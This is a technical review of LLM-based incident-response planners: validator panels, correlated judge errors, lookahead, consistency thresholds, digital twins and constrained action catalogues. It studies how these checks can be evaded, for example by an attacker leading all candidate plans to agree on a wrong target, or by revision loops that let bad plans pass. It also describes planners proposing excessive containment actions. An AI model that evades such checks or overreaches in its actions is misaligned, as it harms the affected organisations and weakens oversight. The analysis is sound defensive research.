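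### Retrieval in other tests

Wang, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *DEFENGRAPH*, used data from a five-day live exercise in which six professional attackers and eight defenders competed over a simulated seaport. The organisers recorded what the human defenders did, which provides a useful comparison. The system, DefenGraph, keeps one graph of the network, known attack behaviour and past responses, and another of recent alerts and incident tickets. The second graph gives more weight to newer entries. When an alert arrives, the software searches for similar alerts on the same machine, then for similar alerts elsewhere, and uses the layout of the network if it finds neither. A language model removes irrelevant results before the planner receives them.

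With GPT-4o as the planner and no retrieval, the system recovered 14% of the actions in the defenders' tickets. With both graphs, it recovered 72%. It proposed almost the same number of actions in each case, 172 and 171, so it was choosing better actions rather than suggesting more. But fault actions, which Wang and colleagues define as those that mistakenly affect harmless services, rose from 5 to 6. The researchers did not test the other three models without retrieval. When they replaced an ordinary text search with the two graphs, fault actions fell slightly for two of these models and rose from 8 to 11 for DeepSeek R1.

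In this test, retrieval made the planner much more useful but no safer. Agentra's result was different, possibly because DefenGraph supplies facts without then checking the plan against a list. The comparison is loose, since the two studies define harm differently and DefenGraph had few faults to remove. Still, it gives some reason to suspect that the checks in Agentra's third step mattered more than the documents.

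Better context can also lead to a broader action. For one alert, DefenGraph proposed blocking a single address when it had only its older knowledge. With access to recent tickets, it found one in which a defender had raised concerns about a range of addresses, and it proposed blocking them all. The human defenders did the same, so the scoring treats this as an improvement. But the range includes the address of a jump host, a machine that administrators go through to reach others, and the researchers elsewhere cite isolating that jump host as an example of overreaction. The alerts were different, and both judgements may be right. Still, a planner that follows defenders' notes will propose a wide block as readily as a narrow one if the notes point to it.

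DefenGraph also depended heavily on those notes. When the researchers emptied the graph of recent events before each exercise, GPT-4o recovered 37% of the defenders' actions instead of 72%. An organisation installing such a system without a good stock of past tickets should expect a result closer to 37%.

In *Advancing Autonomous Incident Response*, Tellache, Amara Korba and colleagues (2025) ran 100 real alerts from their company through a system that searched VirusTotal and a library of reports on past attacks, then had GPT-4o write a response. For many false alarms, there was nothing relevant to find. GPT-4o still wrote a coherent response, even though its prompt told it not to answer if the answer could not be deduced from the context. Three other language models scored the retrieved material and the responses from 1 to 5. Mistral Large, which scored the retrieved material lowest, gave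 it an average of 3.15 for relevance but gave the responses 4.97.

The high score isn't exactly a mistake, because the scoring prompt tested whether the response suited the alert, and a response to a false alarm can suit it perfectly. That is the wrong test for a validator, however. Tellache and colleagues had a security expert check the automatic scores, but only on ten simulated alerts, none of them false alarms, so the check provides little evidence about how false alarms are scored. A simple rule in ordinary software that stopped the planner whenever retrieval returned nothing relevant would be more dependable than an instruction in a prompt, but it would leave some new attacks unanswered because nobody has written about them yet.

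Other results that favour retrieval concern finding evidence more than choosing actions. In one of the malware cases that Cadet and colleagues studied, Claude Sonnet 4 found all the expected evidence with retrieval and half of it without. Without retrieval, only the first 158 of 3,694 log entries fit into the model's context, and these mostly recorded a normal computer startup. The model did badly because the attack came later in the log, and almost any sensible selection of entries would have helped.

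The same researchers asked for defensive actions during an attack on a company's login system. For the first five minutes, Claude Sonnet 4 recommended all three actions that the human defenders took, plus two more. One of the three was restarting the domain controller, and the researchers counted advice to isolate or quarantine it as equivalent because both take it offline. But a restart takes only minutes, whereas isolation lasts until someone reverses it, and nobody may be able to log in meanwhile. Scoring them as equivalent can hide the kind of excessive response that a control layer is supposed to stop.

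*AutoBnB-RAG* (Liu and Anwar, 2025) tested retrieval in a tabletop game where a team of five GPT-4o agents has ten turns to uncover four hidden stages of an attack. Teams won 20% to 33% of games without retrieval, 37% to 50% with technical articles, and 43% to 70% with invented news stories about incidents. All eight kinds of team did at least as well with the invented stories as with the articles. The stories followed the logic of the game's cards, so the agents may have learned from them how to play as much as how to investigate. The game has no containment actions, and agents can't do any harm in it.

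### How a vote among validators should work

Agentra's design allows for a panel of validators, but the experiment used one at a time because the researchers' hardware could not run several large ones together. The case for a panel is therefore still theoretical.

Suppose that a validator approves 20% of bad plans and 90% of good ones. With three such validators voting independently, and approval requiring two votes, the chance that a plan passes is

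3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³,

where *p* is the chance that any one of them approves. The first term covers the three ways of getting exactly two votes, and the second covers getting all three. For a bad plan *p* is 0.2, which gives 0.096 + 0.008, or 10.4%. For a good plan *p* is 0.9, which gives 97.2%. The panel beats a single validator on both counts, halving the number of bad plans that pass and cutting false rejections from 10% to 2.8%.

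Requiring all three votes lets through only 0.8% of bad plans (0.2³), but also only 72.9% of good ones (0.9³). More than a quarter of good plans would go back for revision or wait for a person while the attack continued.

All of this depends on the validators making different mistakes. If all three miss the same bad plans, the panel does no better than a single validator and passes 20% of bad plans under any voting rule. Real validators would fall somewhere between this case and full independence. The right-hand columns of this table assume that all three share a single verdict on 39% of plans and vote independently on the rest, which makes the correlation between any two of them 0.39.

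| Rule | Bad plans passed, independent | Good plans passed, independent | Bad plans passed, correlated | Good plans passed, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One validator | 20% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 97.2% | 14.1% | 94.4% |
| Three of three | 0.8% | 72.9% | 8.3% | 79.6% |

The unanimous rule's performance drops the most. The independent calculation predicted that it would stop nearly every bad plan, but it lets through ten times as many bad plans as predicted and still rejects a fifth of the good ones.

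The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who had nine language models from seven model families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent ones. However many more judges joined, the total could never pass 1/*r*, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, where independent judges would almost never have been. Even when the vote was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time. The panel as a whole scored 72.0%, and its best single member scored 71.8%.

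Other studies find the same problem to different degrees. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had already found this pattern in a much larger collection of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Using validators from different companies therefore helps a little, but choosing more accurate ones may make their remaining mistakes more alike.

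Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built to make such decisions, and found that their errors were correlated too. None of these studies used containment plans, so the correlation among validators in a SOC could be higher or lower than 0.39. It might be higher because Agentra's validators would all read the same incident record, and a false label in that record would mislead all of them, however different the models were. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that models with a common base don't fail independently, and propose varying the validators' instructions, models and sampling settings. None of those changes would correct a false label, but a validator that queried the asset inventory or the original log itself might be able to.

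Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models because it marks their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same ones. It also underrates stronger models because it can't recognise the right answer to a question it would have got wrong. A weak validator checking a strong planner, as in M4, could therefore reject some of the planner's best ideas and still approve mistakes that both models make.

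Letting the planner revise rejected plans gives a bad plan more chances to pass. If the planner only rewords the plan, and a single validator has an independent 20% chance of approving each version, the plan has a 49% chance of passing within three rounds (1 − 0.8³). With the two-of-three panel and independent votes, the chance is still 28%. These figures are pessimistic, because the planner sees the reasons for the rejection and may well correct the fault. But because the loop stops at the first approval, a designer who has measured a validator's error rate on single plans will underestimate how often the whole loop approves a bad one.

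Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting rule on examples with trusted answers before applying it to new ones, because the best rule depends on whether most judges or only a few share the errors. A SOC could use plans for past incidents that analysts have already marked as good or bad. These would need to include false alarms with convincing labels, because Agentra's planner and validator agreed on an unnecessary response most often in those cases.

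## Predicting an action's effect before allowing it

Besides having a validator read the plan, a system can check a proposed action by lookahead, which means predicting what would happen after each possible action and choosing the one that leads to the quickest recovery. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu have developed two methods that do this. Their 2025 method, in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, always recommends the action with the quickest predicted recovery. The newer method, from Hammar and colleagues in February 2026, also tests whether the predictions agree and withholds the action if they don't. Both methods advise a human operator and don't execute anything themselves.

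### Choosing by predicted recovery time

The 2025 method divides recovery into six stages: containing the attack, assessing its extent, preserving evidence, evicting the attacker, hardening the system against a repeat, and restoring service. Six true-or-false values record which stages are complete. The recovery time is the number of actions needed to make all six true.

At each step, the planner proposes three candidate actions. For each candidate, the same model predicts which stages the action would complete, then keeps proposing further actions and predicting their results until it predicts full recovery. It runs this simulation three times per candidate, and the software picks the candidate whose simulated recoveries take the fewest actions on average. Isolating the beaconing workstation might lead to simulated recoveries of six actions. Patching a vulnerability that the workstation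 doesn't have might lead to seven, because the patch completes no stage.

The 2026 definition of a hallucinated action, one that fails to shorten the expected time to recovery, uses the same count of actions. If *T*ₜ is the number of actions still needed at step *t*, assuming the best possible choices from then on, the action *a*ₜ is hallucinated when

E[*T*ₜ₊₁ | *a*₀, …, *a*ₜ] ≥ E[*T*ₜ | *a*₀, …, *a*ₜ₋₁].

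The needless patch leaves the expected time unchanged, and shutting down an unrelated server lengthens it because someone has to undo the damage.

Many excessive responses would not count as hallucinated. Isolating the whole office network, for example, would contain the beaconing and so bring recovery closer. Restoring service is already one of the six stages, so the wider outage might not increase the action count. The planner's prompt does include an instruction to minimize disruption, and Hammar and colleagues point out that designers could extend the consistency test described below to require that services stay available.

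The planner is DeepSeek-R1-14B, a small model that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on 68,000 example tasks and answers. They built 500 from attacks on their own test network and had Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 write the rest in the same style. Before planning, software takes vulnerability numbers and hostnames from the logs and looks them up in threat intelligence. In the researchers' example of a vulnerability newer than the training data, the model suggests isolating the host if it doesn't have the lookup results, but can suggest the specific fix if it does.

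Removing lookahead lengthened recovery much more than removing retrieval did. The average recovery time was 13.46 actions with all three components, 14.68 without retrieval, 20.87 without lookahead and 25.68 without fine-tuning.

### A model checking its own predictions

The weakness of this design is that one model both proposes the actions and predicts their effects. If it believes in a vulnerability that doesn't exist, it may also predict that patching it will help. The 2025 paper proves that lookahead will nevertheless reject every hallucinated candidate if at least one candidate is sound, the model simulates enough recoveries, and

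*δ* > 2*η*‖*J*‖(‖*J̃*‖ + 1).

Here *δ* is the smallest reduction in expected recovery time that a useful action can bring. *η* is an upper bound on the model's error in predicting the next state, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities. ‖*J*‖ is the longest expected recovery time from any state, and ‖*J̃*‖ is the model's estimate of it.

This condition is hard to meet. Suppose every useful action saves one step and the longest recovery takes six, both in reality and in the model's estimate. Then *η* must be below 1/(2 × 6 × 7), or about 0.012. A later model trained on the same examples, described at the end of this section, predicted the recovery state exactly in 98% of test cases. If it assigned the correct state a probability of 0.98 each time, and that state was certain to occur, its error would be 0.04, more than three times the limit.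 The results suggest that lookahead can still work when the condition fails, but the guarantee no longer applies.

The proof also doesn't help if all the candidates are hallucinated. If each has an independent chance *h* of being hallucinated, the chance that all *N* are hallucinated is *hᴺ*, which shrinks exponentially as *N* grows. But the candidates come from one model reading one prompt, so they are even less likely to fail independently than a panel of validators. When the researchers increased the number of candidates, hallucinations fell roughly linearly, not exponentially. They attribute this to the small number of simulated recoveries, but shared mistakes among the candidates could have the same effect.

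The estimate of the hallucination rate *h* also comes from only 30 actions. By the paper's own formula, a sample this small could understate the true rate by 0.28 at 99% confidence. If the observed rate were 10%, the true rate could be as high as 38%. At that rate, three independent candidates would all be hallucinated about 5% of the time instead of 0.1%.

### The consistency test

The February 2026 method adds a check on the predictions before the system acts on them. For *N* candidates with predicted remaining times *T*₁ to *T*ₙ and average *T̄*, the consistency is

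*λ* = exp(−(*β*/*N*) Σ(*T*ᵢ − *T̄*)²).

The sum divided by *N* is the variance of the predictions. Identical predictions give a consistency of 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the predictions spread out, at a rate set by the constant *β*. If *λ* is above a threshold *γ*, the system picks the candidate with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains and seeks more information.

Hammar and colleagues used three candidates and set both *β* and *γ* to 0.9. If the predictions are 5, 5 and 6 actions, their variance is 0.222 and *λ* is exp(−0.2), or about 0.82, so the system abstains. If the predictions are 5, 5 and 5.5, the variance is 0.056 and *λ* is about 0.95, so it acts.

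This test is strict. If two predictions match, the system abstains when the third differs from them by more than about 0.7 of an action. Hammar and colleagues give predictions of 10, 12 and 11 as an example of good agreement, but these score 0.55, so the system would abstain at their own threshold. The formula also ignores scale, so a difference of one action causes abstention whether recovery takes five actions or fifty.

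The test also works against the lookahead it is meant to protect. Lookahead is most useful when one candidate is clearly better than the others, but predictions of 5, 9 and 9 score about 0.04, so the system abstains when the predictions clearly favor one candidate. It may act when the predictions are nearly equal, which is when, by those predictions, the choice matters least. Abstaining is defensible if large differences usually mean that the model's predictions are unreliable, but they may simply mean that two of the three candidates were poor.

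The formula compares only the candidates' predicted times, not their targets, so it can easily miss a mistake that all the candidates share. Suppose a workstation is infected, but the logs seem to show that the infected machine is the company's web proxy. The planner might propose isolating the proxy, blocking its traffic or shutting it down, and predict five remaining actions for each. The variance is then zero and *λ* is 1, so no threshold below 1 would stop the system from cutting off the office while the infected workstation kept running.

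After abstaining, the system gets feedback on the action it would otherwise have chosen, either by trying it in a digital twin (a virtual copy of the network) or by asking a security expert. It adds the feedback to the planner's prompt, and the planner proposes new candidates. Hammar and colleagues prove that this loop eventually produces consistent candidates if the feedback is unbiased, there is a single best action, and the model learns from its prompt as an ideal statistician would. The last assumption is strong. In their experiment, the planner stopped improving after about eight rounds of feedback. They suggest that an operator interrupt the loop if it hasn't settled within 2 to 10 rounds.

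### Calibrating the threshold

Hammar and colleagues set the threshold using examples of failure. They collected 100 sets of candidates in which the action the system would have picked was hallucinated, and calculated the consistency of each. Call these bad sets. To act on no more than a share *κ* of bad sets, the rule sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest and takes as its threshold the score in position

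*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *κ*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 examples and *κ* at 0.05, this is 95.95 rounded up, so the threshold is the 96th score.

Suppose a new bad set is drawn independently from the same distribution as the other 100. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The system acts only if the new score is above the 96th-lowest of the old ones, which would put it in the top five places. The chance of this is 5/101, or just under 5%. Ties can only lower that chance, since the system abstains when a score equals the threshold.

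With fewer than 19 bad sets, the rule can't support a 5% limit, so the system always abstains. A 1% limit needs at least 99. The system would also never act if shared mistakes gave five of the 100 bad sets a perfect consistency of 1, because the threshold would then be 1. Hammar and colleagues arrived at a threshold of 0.9, which under this rule means that at most four of their bad sets scored higher.

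The result is a limit on the chance that the system acts when its preferred candidate is hallucinated. An operator would more likely want to know what share of the executed actions are hallucinated, and the two can be very different. Suppose that 20 of every 100 candidate sets are bad and 80 are good, and that the system acts on 5% of the bad ones, which is one set. The rest depends on how many good sets it accepts:

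| Good sets accepted | Good actions executed | Hallucinated actions executed | Hallucinated share of executed actions | Good sets held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72 | 1 | 1.4% | 8 |
| 50% | 40 | 1 | 2.4% | 40 |
| 10% | 8 | 1 | 11% | 72 |
| 5% | 4 | 1 | 20% | 76 |

The proof holds for every row. In the last row, the test is useless, because a fifth of the executed actions are hallucinated, the same share as among the candidates. A system that ignored consistency and gave each set a random score would end up in this row. Hammar and colleagues present it as an advantage that their guarantee holds for any scoring function, but for the same reason it is no evidence that consistency detects hallucinations. Getting that evidence requires scoring good sets as well.

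### When the next incident is different

The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the new case are independent and come from the same distribution. Ordinary changes, such as a new model version or a reorganised network, can break this assumption. Decisions within one incident aren't independent, because the planner reads the same logs at every step and can repeat the same mistake. After feedback, the prompt also contains material that the calibration prompts probably lacked.

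Attackers are a bigger problem because they can change the distribution on purpose. An intruder with access to a similar planner could try different tactics until one led all the candidates to agree on a wrong target, for example by sending malicious traffic through the proxy. In such an incident, nearly every bad set might score close to 1, and the system would act on nearly all of them instead of 5%. Recalibrating on recent incidents would help with gradual change, but a patient attacker could repeat the search after each new threshold.

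### What the tests measured

Hammar and colleagues tested the February 2026 method on 25 incidents from four public datasets. Recovery took an average of 12.02 actions, compared with 16.21 for the next best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing abstention raised the rate of hallucinated actions from 0.02 to 0.06. The system generated an average of 2.24 feedback requests, apparently per incident, of which 1.13 were unnecessary.

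If those averages are per incident, the system held back only about one sound decision in a recovery of roughly a dozen actions. That would put it near the top row of the table above, so consistency seems to help somewhat in identifying sound actions. Half of the requests were still wasted, and each would take an expert's time or a run in the twin.

The fall in hallucinated actions from 6% to 2% is useful but smaller than the calibration would suggest. If 6% of candidate sets were bad and the system acted on only 5% of those, about 0.3% of its actions would be hallucinated. The gap may arise because the 5% limit applies to a single set of candidates, while the loop keeps generating new ones. A planner that produced five bad sets in a row could have a 23% chance of getting one through (1 − 0.95⁵). Differences between the calibration examples and the test incidents could also contribute.

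Recovery time here is measured in actions rather than minutes. In one test incident, ransomware infects a network of Windows XP servers. The first of the reference plan's six actions is to unplug the infected server and block its connection to the attacker, and the fifth is to upgrade every server to a modern operating system. Each counts as one action, although the first takes minutes and the fifth could take weeks. A plan with fewer actions may therefore not be faster, and the average doesn't show how soon the planner contained the attack. Feedback also adds nothing to the count, because the step counter advances only when the system selects an action.

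The feedback in the test was a written evaluation explaining why the proposed action was effective or ineffective. The experiment therefore shows how much a good explanation improves the planner, but not whether a digital twin could produce one. The comparison with frontier models also favours the new method, since the researchers describe no such feedback or lookahead for those models. In the 2025 tests, the fine-tuned model without lookahead did worse than Gemini 2.5, so testing Gemini with the same lookahead would have been informative.

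The fine-tuning raises another doubt. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* breaks down the 2025 method's results by dataset:

| Dataset | 2025 method | Best frontier model on that dataset | Lead, in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-Malware-2014 | 14.22 | 14.39 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.17 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 12.78 | 12.71 (o3) | −0.07 |
| AIT-IDS-V2-2022 | 14.41 | 15.53 (Gemini 2.5) | 1.12 |
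| CSLE-IDS-2024 | 12.41 | 16.71 (Gemini 2.5) | 4.30 |

The large lead is on CSLE-IDS-2024, which comes from Hammar's own earlier research. Its attacks include the software exploits SambaCry and Shellshock, which the researchers also ran on their test network to create the original training examples. The model may therefore have had an advantage on familiar attacks. The February 2026 method uses the same kind of fine-tuned model, so its average could have benefited too.

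None of this measures a false response rate. The 2025 test included five false alarms, but its tables give no separate results for them. The planning procedure is also a poor fit for false alarms, because it starts with all six recovery stages marked incomplete and keeps proposing actions until the model predicts that they are done. In a false alarm there is nothing to contain or evict, but the method has no separate way to recommend leaving the network alone. The 2025 comparison does report failed recoveries, in which the attack was left unresolved, and the rate was between 3% and 4.5% for every system. Lookahead more than halved the new method's failure rate, from 7.75% to 3.0%, but this only brought the small model roughly level with Gemini, at 3.3%.

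### Testing every action in a digital twin

The February 2026 method consults the twin only after abstaining, so it can miss a mistake that its predictions share. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) instead tests the response in the twin before deployment, whether or not the predictions agree. A conventional planning algorithm first decides which machine to recover, using a simplified model of how the attack might spread. A language model then writes the commands for that machine, and the twin runs them. In three attack scenarios on a five-server network, this system took 15.1% less time to carry out its recovery actions than frontier models did, and its recovery rate was 33.6% higher.

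Running the commands shows whether they work, but it might not reveal that the diagnosis was wrong. The command to isolate the proxy would succeed in the twin even if the diagnosis were wrong. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) therefore also uses the twin to test the diagnosis. One model works out which attack probably occurred, and the twin replays it. The software compares the replay with the real incident, including which machines were affected, which alerts were raised and whether services were still running. If they differ, the model can revise its diagnosis once before planning begins.

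In the workstation case, a planner that blamed the proxy would simulate an attack on the twin's copy of the proxy. The simulated alerts would be for the proxy, but the real EDR alert was for the workstation, so the mismatch would expose the error. This is the only check in this group that could catch a wrong diagnosis before the system acts when every candidate shares it. It would still miss an error if two different attacks left the same traces, and it depends on an accurate twin. If the twin omits that everyone's login depends on one server, isolating that server will look harmless.

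In tests with three attacks on a network of 33 components, this system recovered successfully more often than frontier models, by 18 to 31 percentage points. The system also includes fine-tuned models and a planner that decides the order of repairs, so the improvement doesn't show how much the twin contributed.

Both systems measure time instead of counting actions, which is an improvement. The larger system multiplies each action's duration by the number of compromised machines still waiting for repair. Neither formula penalizes interrupting a healthy service, so a quick action that disconnected half the company could score better than a slower one aimed at a single machine, unless the tests in the twin also checked that everyone else could still work.

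### Replanning when the alerts are a surprise

*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026, AAAI symposium) describes an agent that also checks its predictions against the real network. The agent predicts both the next recovery state and the next security alerts. It chooses an action by lookahead, much as in the 2025 method, and then compares the alerts that follow with those it predicted. If they differ significantly, GPT-5.2 uses both to suggest a different explanation of the attacker's tactics, and the agent makes a new plan.

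If the agent isolates the wrong machine and expects the beaconing to stop, it can infer from continued beaconing that something is wrong. This observed result could let the agent recover from a shared mistake that the consistency test would miss. But the comparison happens after the action has run, so it can limit a reversible mistake, such as an isolation, but can't help if the agent has already wiped a server. Before acting, the agent makes one check, which requires the alerts predicted from its explanation of the attack to match the existing logs reasonably well.

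Gao and colleagues report a recovery time of 10.3, compared with 13.46 for the 2025 method. Without replanning, the agent's recovery time rose to 12.62, a smaller increase than when lookahead or fine-tuning was removed. They suggest that replanning had little chance to help because most test incidents needed only about five actions. The comparison with the 2025 method is doubtful because the scoring may have differed. GPT-5.2 judged which of the new agent's actions were superfluous, but the scores for the older method and the frontier models are identical to those in the 2025 paper, where the researchers had compared actions with their own reference plans. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more lenient judging. The agent is also slow, taking about 20 minutes to generate a five-action plan.

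The agent also predicted alerts much less accurately for harmless activity, the most common category in the test data. Its F1 was 0.57 for this category, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 for the four most common kinds of attack. Gao and colleagues attribute this to false alarms, which follow no pattern the model could learn. On an ordinary day, the agent would therefore often see alerts it hadn't predicted, and might look for a different attack even though there was no attack.

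## Restricting the planner to listed actions and computed choices

A designer can limit which actions the planner can write, instead of predicting what a freely written action would do. The simplest limit is an action catalogue, a fixed list of permitted actions. A stricter design also uses ordinary software to calculate how good each listed action is, which leaves less of the choice to the model.

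### From a listed action to a command

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the planner chooses one of six actions: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script built from a template. The planner also supplies the argument, such as the address to block, but never writes the command. A central server turns the choice into a command for Windows, Linux or macOS.

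The software makes three checks before it runs anything. The action must be on the list. The argument must have the right form, so a "block address" call needs a valid IP address. The finished command must use only approved programs and contain no characters that would let an attacker attach a second command.

This is a typed tool call, in which each field accepts only one type of value. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) applies the same idea to laboratory instruments. A schema sets the units and permitted range of each setting, and the server rejects an invalid call before it reaches the instrument. The paper describes the result as "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety".

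In the beaconing example, the infected workstation and the company's web proxy both have valid addresses, so a check of the argument's format accepts either. In a company with 1,000 computers, a catalogue containing only "isolate a host" still permits 1,000 well-formed calls, only one of which is right.

### Well-formed mistakes

Koutidis and colleagues tested their system with three simulated attacks, using a small open model as the planner. Every action needed a person's approval, and no actions were executed.

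| Simulated attack | Alerts | Actions proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 26 | 36 address blocks | Right action, right target |
| Attacker opens a remote command line | 14 | 1 killed process | Right action, wrong target |
| Abuse of a valid account | 14 | 4 address blocks | Wrong action |

In the second attack, the planner took its target from a field describing the alert instead of using the process number in the log. Koutidis and colleagues explain that the argument check would have refused this call because the target had the wrong form. But if the field had held another process's number, the call would have been well formed and the check would probably have allowed it.

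In the third attack, the planner blocked the attacker's address, which left the stolen account usable from any other address. It should have disabled the account, which was one of its six options. The researchers count this as a contained failure because the planner stayed within a "safe" list, but that list includes deleting files.

A catalogue can also cause missed threats. This one has no entry for patching a vulnerability or reversing a configuration change, and Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that it favours containment over fuller repairs. Adding entries would help, but each one also gives a mistaken planner another way to do damage.

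Some designs restrict the planner further. *SOCpilot* (2026) has the model return a list of action names. Software can easily check their order, but it can't detect from the names alone that the plan targets the wrong machine. *STAIR* (2026) gives the planner only the tools for the current stage of the response and accepts one action at a time. Software then checks the effect on files, processes, ports and services. A check like this could detect that a stolen account still worked after an address was blocked. However, each incident in STAIR's tests came with its own checks, and a SOC facing a new attack would have to write them first.

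### Fixed rules first, then the model

*CyberLLM* (Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues, 2026) applies restrictions at more stages. The system protects vehicles, whose software increasingly comes from many sources and is updated over the air. Fixed rules produce the first findings and first response steps, and language models may add to both.

During detection, ordinary software searches source code for risky patterns and logs for suspicious activity, such as more than ten failed logins in a minute. It also checks the layout of the vehicle's network for dangerous connections. A language model then reads these findings and looks for more. If the model repeats a finding, the software keeps the original version, and the software accepts a new finding only if it is at a new location. The model can therefore add findings but apparently can't remove one, even if it recognises a false alarm.

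Another model call sets the strength of the response to none, soft, moderate or hard. A playbook matched to the rules that fired supplies the core steps, and a model may add more from a list of tools. Its prompt instructs it to prefer tools that observe or verify and not to invent destructive actions. This restriction depends partly on the prompt alone, because the answer format also accepts steps of the type "contain". But software checks the form of each added step and sends it through the same guard as the playbook's steps.

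Petrovic and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to strengthen the plan but never weaken it. The rule prevents the model from dropping a necessary step, but also from removing an excessive one, such as a playbook step that would shut down a component the vehicle needs.

### Four checks and a separate judge

Before a step runs, the guard makes four checks:

- **Task alignment:** the stated objective is on a list of allowed objectives.
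- **Action alignment:** a fixed table lists this kind of action as suitable for the objective.
- **Source authorisation:** every input behind the action came from an authenticated source.
- **Data isolation:** the action writes only to trusted destinations.

A separate language model, the judge, assesses whether the action serves the objective in the given context. The action-alignment check passes only if the fixed table and the judge both accept the action, so the judge can't allow an action that the table blocks.

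A bad judge therefore can't approve actions the table refuses, but it can reject good ones. If the table wrongly refused 5% of correct actions and the judge wrongly refused 10% of the rest, the combined check would refuse 14.5% of correct actions (1 − 0.95 × 0.9).

If a similar guard protected the office with the infected workstation, "Stop the malware" would be an allowed objective, isolation would be a suitable action for that objective, the EDR alert would come from an authenticated source, and the command would go to a trusted product. The planner could choose the proxy by mistake and still pass all four fixed checks, because none of them covers what depends on the target. Only the judge might flag the error, if the context identified the machine as a proxy.

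The source check could also block the right action. Petrovic and colleagues label each input as authenticated, external, from a tool or from memory. If the threat feed counted as external, the guard would block a decision to isolate the workstation based on that feed, even if the feed was correct.

### When a refusal leads to a stronger response

If the guard refuses a step or the response fails, CyberLLM plans again and raises the response by at least one level. Escalating makes sense after a failure, because the attack has survived a milder response, but much less sense after a refusal. The guard may have refused the action because it didn't suit the objective or rested on untrusted evidence, and neither problem calls for a stronger action.

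The rule can turn a correct response into an excessive one. Suppose a soft response is right, and the guard has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing the plan at each level. The system would then use a soft response in 90% of cases, a moderate one in 9%, a hard one in 0.9%, and no response in 0.1%. If a stricter guard doubled the chance of wrongful refusal to 20%, the share of excessive responses would rise from 9.9% to 19.2%.

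In practice, a guard's refusals are unlikely to be independent. If it rejects the soft plan because of its source, it may reject the stronger plans for the same reason and leave the threat unanswered. Neither a stronger response than needed nor no response is good, and which is more likely depends on why the guard refuses plans.

The system's signed memory of past incidents can also raise the response level if a stronger response worked in a similar case, but it can never lower the level. Strong responses may often appear to work, because shutting down a component usually stops an attack on it. Unless the memory also records the disruption these responses cause, responses could become stronger over time.

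It would be safer to raise the level only after a response has run and failed. After a refusal, the system could return the guard's reasons to the planner and keep the same level, or send the case to a person.

### What CyberLLM's test measured

Petrovic and colleagues tested detection on nine pieces of vehicle software with 47 planted vulnerabilities and two clean files. The fixed rules found 16 (34%), and the system found 33 (70%) with GPT-4o added. Neither version reported anything in the clean files.

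The increase is large enough to suggest that the model helps. The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. Even if the two clean files were a random sample, finding nothing in either would be compatible with false alarms in up to 78% of such files, at 95% confidence. The researchers also used those files to check their detection rules during development. They didn't count unexpected findings in the nine vulnerable modules as errors, because some might have been real.

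The scoring was also generous because it counted a finding as correct if it fell within three lines of a planted vulnerability, even if the finding named a different problem.

Petrovic and colleagues conclude that CyberLLM never carries out an unsafe action without approval, but they present no test of the guard to support this. Such a test would count the harmful actions the guard stopped and the correct ones it refused. It would also check whether the plan that followed each refusal was better or just more forceful.

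### Calculating the choice

A catalogue narrows the planner's options but doesn't help it choose between them. *Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, 2026) adds software that calculates how each choice would affect an attacker. The work comes from Horizon3, which sells automated penetration tests (simulated attacks on a customer's network).

Their agents configure an EDR product before an incident rather than responding during one. For example, they decide whether it should block programs from reading stored passwords. If the agents are too restrictive, the main risk is therefore a policy that blocks legitimate software.

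The calculation starts with an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take through a network. It then treats defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first and the attacker picks the best reply. In simple form, the defender looks for

min over *d* of max over *a* of *U*(*d*, *a*),

where *d* is a set of policies, *a* is an attack and *U* is the attacker's expected gain. The attacker's best expected gain against a chosen set of policies is called the game value, so a lower number is better for the defender.

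Suppose an intruder can reach an important server by stealing a password or by running remote commands. These invented figures show the chance of success on each route:

| Policy switched on | Password route | Remote-command route | Game value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Remote-command policy | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Password policy | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

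The remote-command policy stops 90% of the attacks on its route that would otherwise succeed, a larger share than the password policy stops on its own route. But choosing the remote-command policy first achieves nothing because the attacker uses the password route, so the solver chooses the password policy.

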